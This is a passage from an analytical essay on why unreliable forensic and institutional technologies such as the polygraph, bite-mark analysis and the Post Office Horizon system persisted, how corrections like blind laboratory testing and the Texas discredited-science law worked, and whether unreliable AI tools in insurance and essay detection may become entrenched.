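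Sellers can exploit this ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. They also show that sellers will behave honestly under three conditions: customers are alike, it is wasteful to have one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it, and customers can either verify what they received or hold the seller liable for doing too little. But in Chiu and Karni's (2020) model, from *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, customers can't assess what they need before or after buying, and some fraud always persists.

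The theory of credence goods, which are products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, only partly explains why these technologies stayed in use. The polygraph resembles a credence good because an agency can't tell from using it how many spies it missed. But the theory assumes that a bad purchase hurts the buyer. A driver who suspects a garage of cheating him has a reason to try another, whereas a police department that buys a bad drug kit loses only about $2, and the greater harm falls on the person wrongly jailed. The theory also assumes that the buyer and seller are separate, but the FBI's hair and bullet examiners worked for the FBI. It doesn't fit the fake bomb detectors either, because Iraq could easily have tested them.

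Horizon reversed the liability condition. When the accounts were wrong, the contract let the Post Office collect the difference from the operator, so operators paid for the software's faults even though they were least able to inspect it.

### Feedback that only confirms

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) point out in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that experience makes people more accurate only if they find out whether they were right. In most of the cases in the table, users rarely found out.

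Partial feedback can mislead people more than none. Suppose an examiner questions 200 people, half of them liars, and tosses a coin to decide whom to accuse. He accuses 50 liars and 50 honest people. If 30 of the accused liars then confess and no honest person does, he learns the truth in only 30 of the 200 cases, and he was right in all 30. After a few years of this, he would sincerely believe that the coin detects liars.

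Guilty pleas, some from innocent people, seemed to confirm that the roadside drug kits worked, and bombs found during searches seemed to confirm that the bomb detectors used in Iraq did too. Even accurate feedback did not always lead to a correction. Fujitsu logged errors in Horizon, but the prosecutions continued.

### How knowledge of a case hides mistakes

Investigators can't rely on contradictions with their other evidence to expose a bad test if the examiner already knows that evidence and leans towards it without meaning to.

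*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether background information could change the judgments of five fingerprint experts. The experts had agreed to take part in an experiment at some point in the following year, but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The experts were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three said the prints definitely did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one again judged them a match.

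The experiment included only five people and had no comparison group that re-examined prints without the story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners sometimes change their minds even without outside pressure, so the story may not explain every reversal. But another experiment, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

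Subjectivity and bias can also affect DNA analysis when a sample mixes several people's DNA. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) examines a sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of those men. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

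The comparison was not randomised, so the original analysts may have differed from the others in ways besides what they knew. The disagreement among the 17 is harder to attribute to such differences, because they all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines.

Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a picture of a robber and three faces, all presumably of innocent people, that a facial recognition search had supposedly returned. Each face came with a randomly assigned detail: the man had committed similar crimes, had been in prison at the time, or had served in the Coast Guard. Among the 84 participants who picked someone, 51 percent chose the man with the similar crimes, compared with 26 and 23 percent for the other two. In a separate task, random confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they picked. None of the participants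 were trained examiners, but many police officers who run these searches have no formal training either.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. This bias is strongest when the evidence is unclear, as with distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, cites research showing that fingerprint experts see information about a suspect's criminal history, which could bias them, more than 40 percent of the time.

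A jury that hears about a confession, and then about a match that the confession influenced, counts the confession twice. This is a problem even if knowing the case makes examiners more accurate, as some of them argue. They may be right in the narrow sense that a suspect with a record is more likely to be guilty. But William Thompson's mathematical model, summarised in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, shows that when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply.

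This mechanism could have operated wherever a person interpreted the result, as with polygraph charts, bite marks, hairs, burned rooms and lists of similar faces. It matters less for Horizon, which calculated shortfalls without any information about whom anyone suspected. Epic's first sepsis model is an intermediate case, because its predictions partly reflected the doctors' suspicions, much as a human examiner's conclusions might have.

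### Lock-in

A technology can also survive because so many people already use it. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur developed this idea in the 1980s. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because offices had it and offices bought because typists knew it. (Other economists dispute that the rival layouts were any better.)

In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next one. Suppose each adds an amount *r*, and the established technology has *n* more users than its rival. A newcomer who thinks the rival is better by an amount *d* will still choose the established technology if:

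***rn* > *d***

Legal precedent helped keep bite-mark evidence in use, and Epic's records software gave its sepsis model an advantage over competitors. VICE reports that tuition for a polygraph licence is between $4,495 and $5,750, and quotes Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent, who said people use the test "because there's a whole industry around it". Fees of that size might give an individual examiner a reason to keep using the polygraph, but they are trivial for the Pentagon.

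Lock-in explains little about why drug kits stayed in use, because a police department can stop buying them, as Houston did. It also explains little about bullet-lead analysis, since David and Arthur were trying to explain how a worse technology could beat a better one, and bullet-lead analysis usually had no better rival.

### Legitimacy and protection from blame

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt techniques because these make them look rational and modern, whether or not the techniques improve their work. Such organisations have a reason to avoid evaluation, which could only damage that impression. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept their credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan thought the arrangement depends on everyone assuming that everyone else is competent and acting in good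 faith, and they did not consider the people involved frauds.

Several of the cases seem to fit this pattern, including the Post Office's reluctance to commission an independent review of Horizon and the judges' trust in the dental board's certificates.

However, the Department of Energy paid for the review that undermined its own polygraph screening, and the FBI requested the review that led it to abandon bullet matching. Meyer and Rowan's theory would not have predicted either decision. They also cited hospitals as organisations that try to ignore data on cure rates, which poorly describes the researchers at Michigan who tested the sepsis model. Their paper is theoretical and ends with hypotheses for others to test, so it can suggest what to look for in these cases but provides no independent evidence about them.

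They also remark that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Officials seldom have to explain why polygraph screening turned away honest applicants, but one who abolished it a year before a spy was discovered would have to explain that decision to Congress. The commission that called for more polygraph tests after the Hanssen case did not judge their accuracy, and may have wanted to be seen to act.

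Fear of blame is a plausible motive for keeping a test when a missed case would make the news, as with the polygraph, the bomb detectors and the sepsis alerts. It is a poor explanation for bite-mark analysis, since nobody would have blamed a prosecutor for not calling a dentist to testify. The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial, because people rarely write down that they are keeping a test to protect themselves.

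### Income and professional identity

Some American crime laboratories receive money when a defendant is convicted. Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks argued in 2013 that arrangements like this give the criminal justice system an incentive to convict innocent people. A 2019 conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences lists 17 states with such fees and reports that Tennessee collected more than $22 million over 11 years from drink-driving convictions alone. North Carolina's *House Bill 722* (2025) includes a clause under which judges "shall, upon conviction, order payment" of the state laboratory's costs, up to $600.

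Such fees are a bad way to fund a laboratory, but these figures show only that the incentive exists, not that any analyst changed a result because of it. Analysts don't personally collect the fee. The fees also can't explain much about the ten technologies, because Texas, where the Willingham case and Houston's mistaken drug convictions happened, is not on the list, and the FBI laboratory is federal.

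People who work on the cases can also have financial motives. A former Post Office investigator said his team's bonuses depended partly on how much money it recovered. Experts hired by one side also tend to reach conclusions that help that side, which Dror (2025) calls adversarial allegiance.

Professional pride may matter as much as money. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that examiners would stick to their earlier decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time on the experiment. Charlton was sincere, and he later co-wrote the paper that proved him wrong. A profession whose members all share his original confidence will see little point in testing itself. The FBI had too few bullet examiners to form such a profession, which may have helped the bureau drop their method.

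### The argument that users had good reasons

All the explanations so far assume that keeping a weak test is some kind of failure. A police chief or security official might answer that the test led to confessions, deterred wrongdoing or saved time, and that without it staff would have had only their own judgment.

John Larson, who built an early version of the polygraph in 1921, told the examiners he trained never to bluff a suspect into confessing, but his rival Leonarde Keeler made bluffing central to the method. In *The Lie Detectors*, Alder cites surveys from the 1930s in which Keeler and his followers obtained confessions from 60 percent of the people they accused of lying. The Indiana State Police, whose examiner had trained under Larson, obtained them from 6 percent. The suspects may have differed, and nobody knows how many of the confessions were true, but a tenfold gap between examiners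 using similar machines suggests that most of the benefit came from the bluff. Navarro makes a similar point about the modern test, which he says works "because we can point to a machine and say you're lying".

Drug kits also fit this explanation, because they are fast and the alternative at the roadside is an officer's guess. Facial recognition fits too, because it can produce a lead when detectives have nothing else. A sepsis alert could reasonably supplement the judgment of a nurse with a dozen patients, though the case is much stronger for Epic's second version than its first. The explanation fails for the bomb detectors, because searching cars by hand would have found more bombs. It is also weak for the old signs of arson, because the honest alternative was to record the fire's cause as undetermined.

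What is sensible for the user may also be bad for everyone else. Suppose a test brings its user a benefit *b*, its errors do total harm *h*, and the user bears a share *s* of that harm. A user who considers only his own interests keeps the test if:

***b* > *sh***

Suppose a quick guilty plea saves a prosecutor's office $1,000 of work, and the kit's mistakes do an average of $10,000 of harm per plea. The office bears 5 percent of that harm, or $500, through appeals and embarrassment. It still comes out $500 ahead, so it keeps the kit, but the public as a whole is $9,000 worse off. These numbers are invented, but the third column of the table suggests that *s* was usually small.

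A purely calculating user would also want to know how large *b* was, but security agencies had not measured what the polygraph added. The officials who thought that a pass cleared someone of suspicion believed that the polygraph worked, and were not knowingly keeping an unreliable test because it was useful.

### What the cases share, and what they cannot prove

In every row of the table, the people who chose the technology did not bear most of the harm from its mistakes, and the people who did could not easily show that a result was wrong. These two groups were less separate in hospitals and at Iraqi checkpoints. False alarms in hospitals wasted the staff's own time, but the hospitals could switch the alerts off. The police using the detectors at checkpoints could die in an explosion, but they had not chosen the device.

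Poor feedback affected nearly every technology in the table, with Horizon and the sepsis model as partial exceptions. The other causes applied to fewer cases. Lock-in was strong for bite marks, Horizon and the sepsis model, but weak for the kits and bomb detectors. Corruption mattered in Iraq but has no clear counterpart in the other cases. Biased interpretation can occur only where a person interprets the results, and bullet matching did not bring large profits.

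Even the two universal features can't be enough to keep a bad test in use. DNA testing of a clean sample from one person has both, because the police choose it and a defendant who suffers from a laboratory mistake will struggle to prove it. Yet DNA testing has lasted because it works. To learn whether these features help bad tests survive, researchers would need to follow a large group of technologies from the day institutions adopted them, including good ones and ones that users dropped after a few months. Eight notorious cases can't represent that group, and with this many explanations and only ten technologies, almost any explanation will fit several technologies.

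The FBI laboratory probably offers the most informative comparison, because the same management dropped bullet matching and kept hair comparison. However, the two methods differed in several ways, including the number of practitioners and the new role that DNA testing gave to hair comparison, and one pair of methods is not enough to show which difference mattered most.

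## Which corrections worked

It usually took one remedy to stop the use of an unreliable technology and another to help the people it had already harmed. The FBI ended bullet-lead matching with one decision but was slow to help people convicted using such evidence. The British Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions about a decade after the Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting.

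The table gives an example of each main remedy. Choosing a date for the first strong evidence takes some judgment. For Horizon, the table uses 2010, when Post Office lawyers received Fujitsu's paper on a serious fault, although Fujitsu's engineers had known about other faults for years.

| Remedy | Example | First strong evidence | Correction | Use that continued | Repair of past harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
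| Statutory ban | Polygraphs in private firms | 1983 | 1988, after 5 years | An estimated 15% of tests | None |
| Withdrawal by the owner | Bullet lead | 1991 | 2005, after 14 years | None | Letters to prosecutors, a few new trials |
| Expert review | Polygraphs at the Department of Energy | 1983 | 2006, after 23 years | Random tests and tests for cause | None reported |
| Consensus standard | Old signs of arson | 1977 | 1992, after 15 years | Widespread for years | None directly |
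| Exclusion by courts | Bite marks | 1960 | No general exclusion by late 2026 | Some | Case by case |
| Pooled litigation | Horizon | 2010 | 2019, after 9 years | Prosecutions had mostly stopped | About £20,000 per claimant |
| Criminal prosecution | ADE 651 bomb detector | 2009 | 2013, after 4 years | Iraqi checkpoints until 2016 | Punishment of the seller |
| Journalism and drama | Horizon convictions | 2019 | 2024, after 5 years | Prosecutions had mostly stopped | Hundreds of convictions quashed |
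| Outside testing | First sepsis model | 2021 | 2022, after 14 months | More than 100 organisations in 2025 | None |
| Compulsory laboratory check | Drug kits in Houston | 1974 | 2015, after 41 years | Roadside use until 2017 | Many convictions overturned |

The remedies can't be ranked by the gaps, because some technologies were easier to correct than others. A remedy that people try only after everything else has failed will also look slow.

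### Bans and withdrawals

A ban is easiest to enforce when the people it protects can see someone breaking it. Job applicants know when they are given a polygraph test, so private employers could not easily evade the 1988 law. But lawmakers tend to exempt the users who resist most. Congress exempted government agencies, and Colorado's 2026 law on drug test kits does not cover prisons.

An organisation that controls a method can end its use completely, as the FBI did with bullet lead analysis. The FBI did not control hair comparison outside its own laboratory, and Epic needed each hospital to switch to its new sepsis model.

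A technology's owner is also poorly placed to repair the damage, because the more openly it admits a fault, the more old cases it may have to reopen. Rod Ismay warned the Post Office of this in a 2010 report.

### Expert reviews and professional standards

The National Research Council's reviews changed practice when the people who received them also controlled the technology. The FBI laboratory's director could stop bullet matching himself, while the Department of Energy cut its polygraph screening only after two senators objected to its first plan. Nobody who received the council's 2009 criticism of bite-mark analysis had that control over the technique, and 16 years later prosecutors in Louisiana were still defending Jimmie Duncan's bite-mark conviction.

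An unfavourable review doesn't reliably prevent a new programme either. The Department of Energy began its polygraph screening 16 years after a congressional review found too little evidence to support screening employees this way.

Professional standards depend even more on outside pressure. Fire investigators resisted the NFPA 921 guide until the Supreme Court's *Kumho* decision made it likely that judges would exclude testimony from those who ignored it. The dental board's voluntary 1986 guidelines told dentists how to collect and compare bite marks, but they failed as a standard because a careful procedure did not make the comparison valid.

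### How judges apply the reliability test

American judges kept the polygraph out of most trials from 1923. If they had treated other doubtful evidence the same way, most of the forensic cases would have ended early. In 1993, *Daubert* gave federal judges more explicit grounds for excluding such evidence, and several researchers have since studied how judges used them.

Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, searched for every opinion that cited *Daubert* in the six years after it was decided. Criminal defendants challenged the reliability of government experts 67 times in the federal appeals courts, and the prosecution won all but six. In civil cases, defendants who challenged the other side's experts won most of the time. Federal trial judges also wrote far more about expert reliability in civil cases. Opinions on the subject rose about fivefold in criminal cases and 34-fold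 in civil ones from the six years before *Daubert* to the six years after.

Part of this contrast may have an innocent explanation. Convicted defendants bring most criminal appeals, and appeals courts give trial judges a lot of leeway over expert testimony. Civil and criminal courts also hear different kinds of expert, so prosecution experts might be better than those in civil cases.

*Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?* addresses the last possibility by examining 57 federal and state opinions on a single kind of expert, fire and arson experts, in civil and criminal cases. Which side offered the expert had a large effect on whether the judge admitted the testimony, even after controlling for factors such as the expert's qualifications and the judge's politics. The bias was weaker on appeal but still present. With only 57 opinions, the size of the effect is uncertain.

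State courts matter more, since they handle most prosecutions. *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Garrett and Fabricant, 2018) collected 229 state criminal rulings that quoted the reliability requirement in Rule 702 and discussed it at least briefly. Courts held that a prosecution expert should not have testified in 16 rulings and upheld the exclusion of a defence expert in 34. Judges rarely discussed error rates, and usually admitted evidence because earlier courts had done so or because the expert had good credentials. The collection leaves out decisions without a written opinion, so it can't show how often judges exclude weak experts before trial.

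Two 2015 rulings on bite-mark evidence show how much the setting can matter. In a civil suit by a wrongly convicted man, a federal judge in Illinois cited an error rate of 63 percent and doubted that bite-mark analysis could satisfy Rule 702. Four months later, a Florida judge in a criminal case admitted bite-mark evidence under a state rule with the same wording. The judge knew of the 63 percent figure but considered it irrelevant because bite-mark analysis was a "comparison-based science".

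Judges can apply the test more strictly when they want to. In 2017 a North Carolina appeals court held that a fingerprint examiner should not have given her conclusions, because she could explain them only by citing her training and experience. But it let the conviction stand because of the other evidence. Garrett and Fabricant think that the wording of Rule 702 is clear enough and that judges' attitudes are the larger problem. If they are right, the 2023 amendment to the rule may not change much by itself.

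### Lawsuits, prosecutions and the press

Suing as a group worked against the Post Office because one system had harmed hundreds of people in the same way, and one organisation with money was responsible for it. People convicted on bite-mark evidence had no single system or organisation to sue. Different dentists had testified against them in different states, and a fault in one dentist's opinion did not prove a fault in another's. A single claimant can win broader changes if someone else pays for the case. Robert Williams did so in Detroit with the American Civil Liberties Union's help, but the rules he won apply only in that city.

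Criminal prosecution suits deliberate dishonesty, such as James McCormick's sale of fake bomb detectors. It can still fail, as it did when an American jury acquitted the sellers of the Quadro Tracker, the earlier fraud McCormick copied.

Prosecutors can also punish someone who misuses a valid method. A former DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, accused of cutting corners and ignoring testing protocols, pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026 (Associated Press, *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal*, 2026). She was sentenced to ten years in prison that September. Her tampering had upended convictions and led to shorter sentences for some defendants (Miller, *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA*, 2026). But prosecution is of little use against people who sincerely believe in their methods, as most of the dentists, fire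 investigators and hair examiners seem to have done.

Journalists and dramatists mostly sped up corrections for which the evidence already existed, such as the FBI's review of bullet-lead testimony and the law that cleared the Post Office's operators. In both cases the victims were sympathetic, and someone in office could act quickly. Without such a person, good reporting can have little effect for a long time. Duncan, for example, waited 15 years for a new hearing after Radley Balko wrote about his case.

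### The Texas law on discredited science

In 2013 Texas became the first state to pass a law for people convicted on scientific evidence that experts no longer accept. Cameron Todd Willingham's execution was one of the events that led to it. Under Article 11.073 of the state's criminal procedure code, a prisoner can present scientific evidence that was unavailable at the trial or that contradicts what the prosecution relied on. The prisoner must show that, more likely than not, the jury would not have convicted if it had heard this evidence.

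The new law changed the outcome of Neal Robbins's case. A medical examiner had told his jury that a child died of asphyxiation, but her office later changed the cause of death to "undetermined". In 2011 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, refused him a new trial because he could not prove that the original testimony was false. Days after the law took effect, Robbins applied again with no new facts, and the court granted him a new trial. In 2018 the court also granted relief under the law to Steven Chaney, whose jury had heard the "one in a million" claim about a bite mark, and declared him innocent.

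Such successes are uncommon. Hebron-Jones and Irons (2026), in *Brief of the Texas Defender Service as Amicus Curiae*, count 91 applications that the court decided between September 2013 and February 2026. It granted 17 and rejected at least 37 on procedural grounds without considering the science. The results differed sharply by sentence:

| Applicants | Applications decided | Granted |
|---|---|---|
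| Sentenced to death | 35 | 0 |
| Other sentences | 56 | 17 (30%) |

Much of the gap is due to procedure. A prisoner who has already made one application normally needs the court's permission to make another, and must show that the new claim was unavailable the first time. People on death row have usually applied before. Through 2023, the court rejected 18 of their 25 applications without reviewing the claim, often in a paragraph of standard wording, so the next applicant learns little about what a successful claim would need.

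DNA claims also did much better than others. Of the applications decided by the end of 2023, 11 of the 32 that included DNA claims succeeded, compared with 4 of the other 42. This is partly because DNA can show that someone else committed the crime, whereas discrediting a burn pattern only removes a reason to think that the defendant did. The law was supposed to help in both situations, but Hebron-Jones and Irons argue that the court in practice expects applicants to prove their innocence, which is more than the law requires.

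The Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, did not estimate how many of the rejected claims deserved to succeed. Some were surely weak, but a court that rejects a claim on procedural grounds has not determined whether it was weak. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed letting the court deny these claims only in a written decision that addressed their merits.

### Robert Roberson

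Robert Roberson could become the first person on death row to win a new trial under the Texas law. In 2003 a jury convicted him of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. Prosecutors argued that he had shaken her violently (Texas Public Radio, 2025). Doctors who diagnose "shaken baby syndrome" infer such shaking from injuries inside a child's head, but many experts now say that accidents and illness can cause the same injuries.

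Texas planned to execute Roberson on October 17, 2024. A bipartisan group of state lawmakers subpoenaed him to testify, and the Texas Supreme Court halted the execution less than two hours beforehand while it considered whether they had the power to do so. It later ruled that a subpoena could not hold up an execution indefinitely, and the state rescheduled the execution for October 16, 2025.

A week before that date, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stopped the execution by five votes to four (Texas Tribune, 2025). The year before, it had overturned Andrew Roark's conviction in another shaken baby case. In *Ex parte Robert Leslie Roberson, III* (2025), the court dismissed Roberson's two newest applications but reopened an older one. It told the trial court to consider only whether he deserves relief under Article 11.073 in light of Roark's case.

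The dissenting judges thought a hearing would be pointless. Judge Parker argued that Nikki's injuries showed she had been beaten, and that shaking had been Roberson's own defence because it made the death look unintentional (quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Texas Court Steps In to Prevent Possible Wrongful Execution of Robert Roberson* (2025)). If she is right about the trial, discrediting the shaking theory could hurt his case. But Roberson's lawyers also dispute that anyone attacked Nikki, and a hearing with expert testimony is a sensible way to find out what the injuries show.

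That hearing has been delayed. In June 2026 the state missed a deadline for its written arguments and asked for more time, according to KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*. On December 4, nearly 14 months after the stay, Roberson's lawyers were still asking the trial court to set dates, according to KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing*.

Even a favourable finding might not free him, because the Court of Criminal Appeals has the final say in the state. In September 2026, the court rejected a trial judge's conclusion that Melissa Lucio, another parent on death row, was "actually innocent" of killing her daughter (Vertuno, 2026, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*). Her case involved a similar dispute over whether a child's injuries were accidental, though it did not depend on the 2013 law.

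### Testing laboratories without their knowledge

Outside testing exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model because independent researchers already had the data. Such testing fails when outsiders can't get the information they need, as with the Johns Hopkins polygraph software.

Crime laboratories could measure how often their analysts make errors by testing them with samples whose answers the laboratory already knows. Accredited laboratories already have to do this, but the analysts usually know it is a test. A national study in 1977 found more errors, both false matches and missed matches, when analysts did not know they were being tested.

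The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the police, began a blind testing programme in 2015. The city's previous laboratory, run by the police, had to close its DNA section after a damning audit in 2002. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect, an address and an offence. They prepare evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol, and send it in through the police property room. The centre aims for these tests to make up about 5 percent of its casework.

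Analysts were good at spotting the tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The centre gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who detects a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess. It uses the analysts' reasons to make later tests more convincing.

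By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 blind cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. The centre judged every result satisfactory and blamed the few unexpected answers on how its staff had prepared the samples. Analysts in the drug section completed 253 tests without recognising them. If the section got one sample in 100 wrong, it would have about an 8 percent chance of making no mistakes in 253 tests, so its true error rate is probably below 1 percent but could be slightly higher. The tests also revealed two weak procedures, which the centre changed.

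The firearms results are harder to interpret. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 2015 and 2021 examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they could also answer "inconclusive", which the centre did not count as an error, and they did so in 31 percent of same-gun comparisons and 74 percent of different-gun comparisons. They ruled out the wrong gun in only 37 of the 143 different-gun comparisons. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, and examiners are right to admit uncertainty. Even so, a jury told only that examiners made no errors would not learn how seldom they cleared an innocent person's gun.

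Supplies for the programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, roughly what the Houston centre paid for its ordinary open tests, although Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory would also need at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such programmes can give judges the error rates they are meant to consider under *Daubert*. That is plausible for drugs, blood alcohol and fingerprints, where staff can easily make realistic samples. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, reports that Houston has inserted 376 fingerprints into 144 blind cases over two years. Realistic bite marks are much harder to make, and a police polygraph unit would need to test people who were really lying and had something to lose.

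### Whether better evidence is enough

Scientists often hope that people will stop using a technology once a good enough study shows that it doesn't work. Medicine is a fair test of this hope, because doctors learn to read clinical trials and generally want their patients to recover.

In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. The evidence supported the practice in 138, and the rest were inconclusive. These results show that ineffective practices can become standard even in a field with strong scientific traditions. The 40 percent figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they have doubts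 about.

Doctors respond to such trials in different ways. In 2001 a Belgian trial suggested that keeping blood sugar within a narrow, low range saved lives in intensive care. In 2009 a much larger international trial found that it increased deaths. Daniel Niven and colleagues (2015) followed blood-sugar control in 113 American intensive care units over this period. The units gradually adopted the practice after the first trial but showed little or no sign of abandoning it after the second.

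Use of hormone therapy for menopause, by contrast, fell quickly. In July 2002, a large American trial linked a common combination of hormones to breast cancer, heart disease and strokes. Within a year, prescriptions for the leading brand of that combination had fallen by about two thirds, according to Adam Hersh and colleagues (2004). The women taking it had seen the news and could refuse the pills, while a patient in intensive care is rarely able to question a blood-sugar target.

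The technology cases fit this contrast fairly well. Strong evidence led to quick change when the people who received it could stop using the technology and had some reason to, as hospitals did with false sepsis alarms. It did little for defendants, who had the strongest reason to object but no control over what prosecutors used. Nearly every correction in the table required better evidence, but somebody with authority also had to want to act on it. Evidence alone was not enough in the case of the FBI's bullet examiners, who had evidence against their own claims in 1991, or of Fujitsu, which had its error log.

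### What corrections cost

When employers could no longer use the polygraph, many bought written honesty tests to identify dishonest applicants. These tests ask about matters such as past theft and attitudes to it. In 1990 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that the tests could predict dishonest behaviour. A 2012 review by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the tests could predict misconduct at work to some extent, but predicted job performance less well than earlier reviews had suggested. Studies by the tests' publishers also reported better results for job performance than other studies did. A written test is less frightening than a polygraph, but when employers switched, they had no good evidence that it was more accurate.

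A correction can also remove something useful. A bullet-lead match made it somewhat more likely that two bullets came from the same source, so some guilty people may have benefited when the FBI stopped testing. Fire investigators who record more causes as undetermined will sometimes let an arsonist go. Later research on hormone therapy found smaller risks for women who began it near menopause, so some of those who stopped in 2002 probably gave up a treatment that was helping them.

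If an independent check exists, such losses are a reason to correct how a technology is used rather than ban it. Houston's 2015 rule corrected the use of drug test kits, but innocent people in custody had to wait for the laboratory's results. Colorado avoids this detention for minor drug charges by issuing summonses.

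## Whether unreliable AI systems will become entrenched

Some AI systems now in use closely resemble the polygraph and Horizon, but others hardly do. In *Technologies in the Twilight Zone*, the British legal scholar Oswald (2019) compared early lie detectors with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. She argued that they work very differently but both try to predict something about a person from how other people have behaved.

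In a shorter article, Oswald describes *People v. Kenny*, a 1938 New York trial in which a Jesuit psychologist testified that his lie detector was completely accurate. Six jurors later called the results conclusive proof, and one said, "The machine decided." Most American courts kept rejecting such evidence, but police and employers used lie detectors anyway. Oswald expects machine learning to spread in the same way, into any use that no rule prevents.

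The polygraph's history fits her prediction, but she chose that example, which makes it weaker evidence. DNA testing also had confident promoters and judges with little experience of it, and it turned out far better than the polygraph. Machine learning is used to build many different tools, so each use has to be compared separately. Whether an unreliable tool becomes entrenched depends mostly on who is harmed by its mistakes and whether anyone who could stop using it finds out about them.

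### Insurance denials that patients rarely challenge

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. One program, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. In 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary makes it, alleging that the company stopped paying when the estimated time ran out. They say that patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not decide coverage. A federal judge let part of the case continue in February 2025.

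The 90 percent figure likely overstates the program's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low number of appeals matters more for entrenchment, because it means the insurer hears about few of the program's mistakes.

National data show more appeals but a similar pattern. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in January 2025 that private Medicare plans had denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, a count that includes denials made with and without AI. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these denials and won 81.7 percent of the appeals at least in part. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 306,000 denials, while about 2.8 million were never appealed. If even a quarter of those were wrong, about 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected that year.

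A police department gains little when a drug kit wrongly flags someone, but an insurer saves money on every wrong denial that nobody appeals. The US government has created a similar incentive in WISeR, a trial that began in six states in January 2026. Contractors use AI to review certain treatments under traditional Medicare and earn a share of the spending they prevent, though a clinician must review each denial.

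California has also required a doctor or other qualified professional to make such decisions since January 2025. How much this protects patients depends on how carefully the professional reviews each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a much simpler program, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

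### Students accused of using AI

Many schools and universities use software that estimates whether a student's essay came from a chatbot. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of about 1 percent, and Vanderbilt calculated that at that rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022.

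Some detectors were much worse than that. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. The best products have since improved. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that one detector, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on longer texts, although other detectors still made them.

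A student who wrote an essay alone may have no way to prove it except by showing earlier drafts. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation later reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university said these figures were overstated, but it also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating.

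Detectors are easier to abandon than Horizon was, because a university can switch one off without reopening its accounts. Teachers can also use supervised exams instead. But a better detector may be more dangerous for the few students it wrongly flags, because a disciplinary panel will have more reason to believe it.

### Invented citations and AI-written police reports

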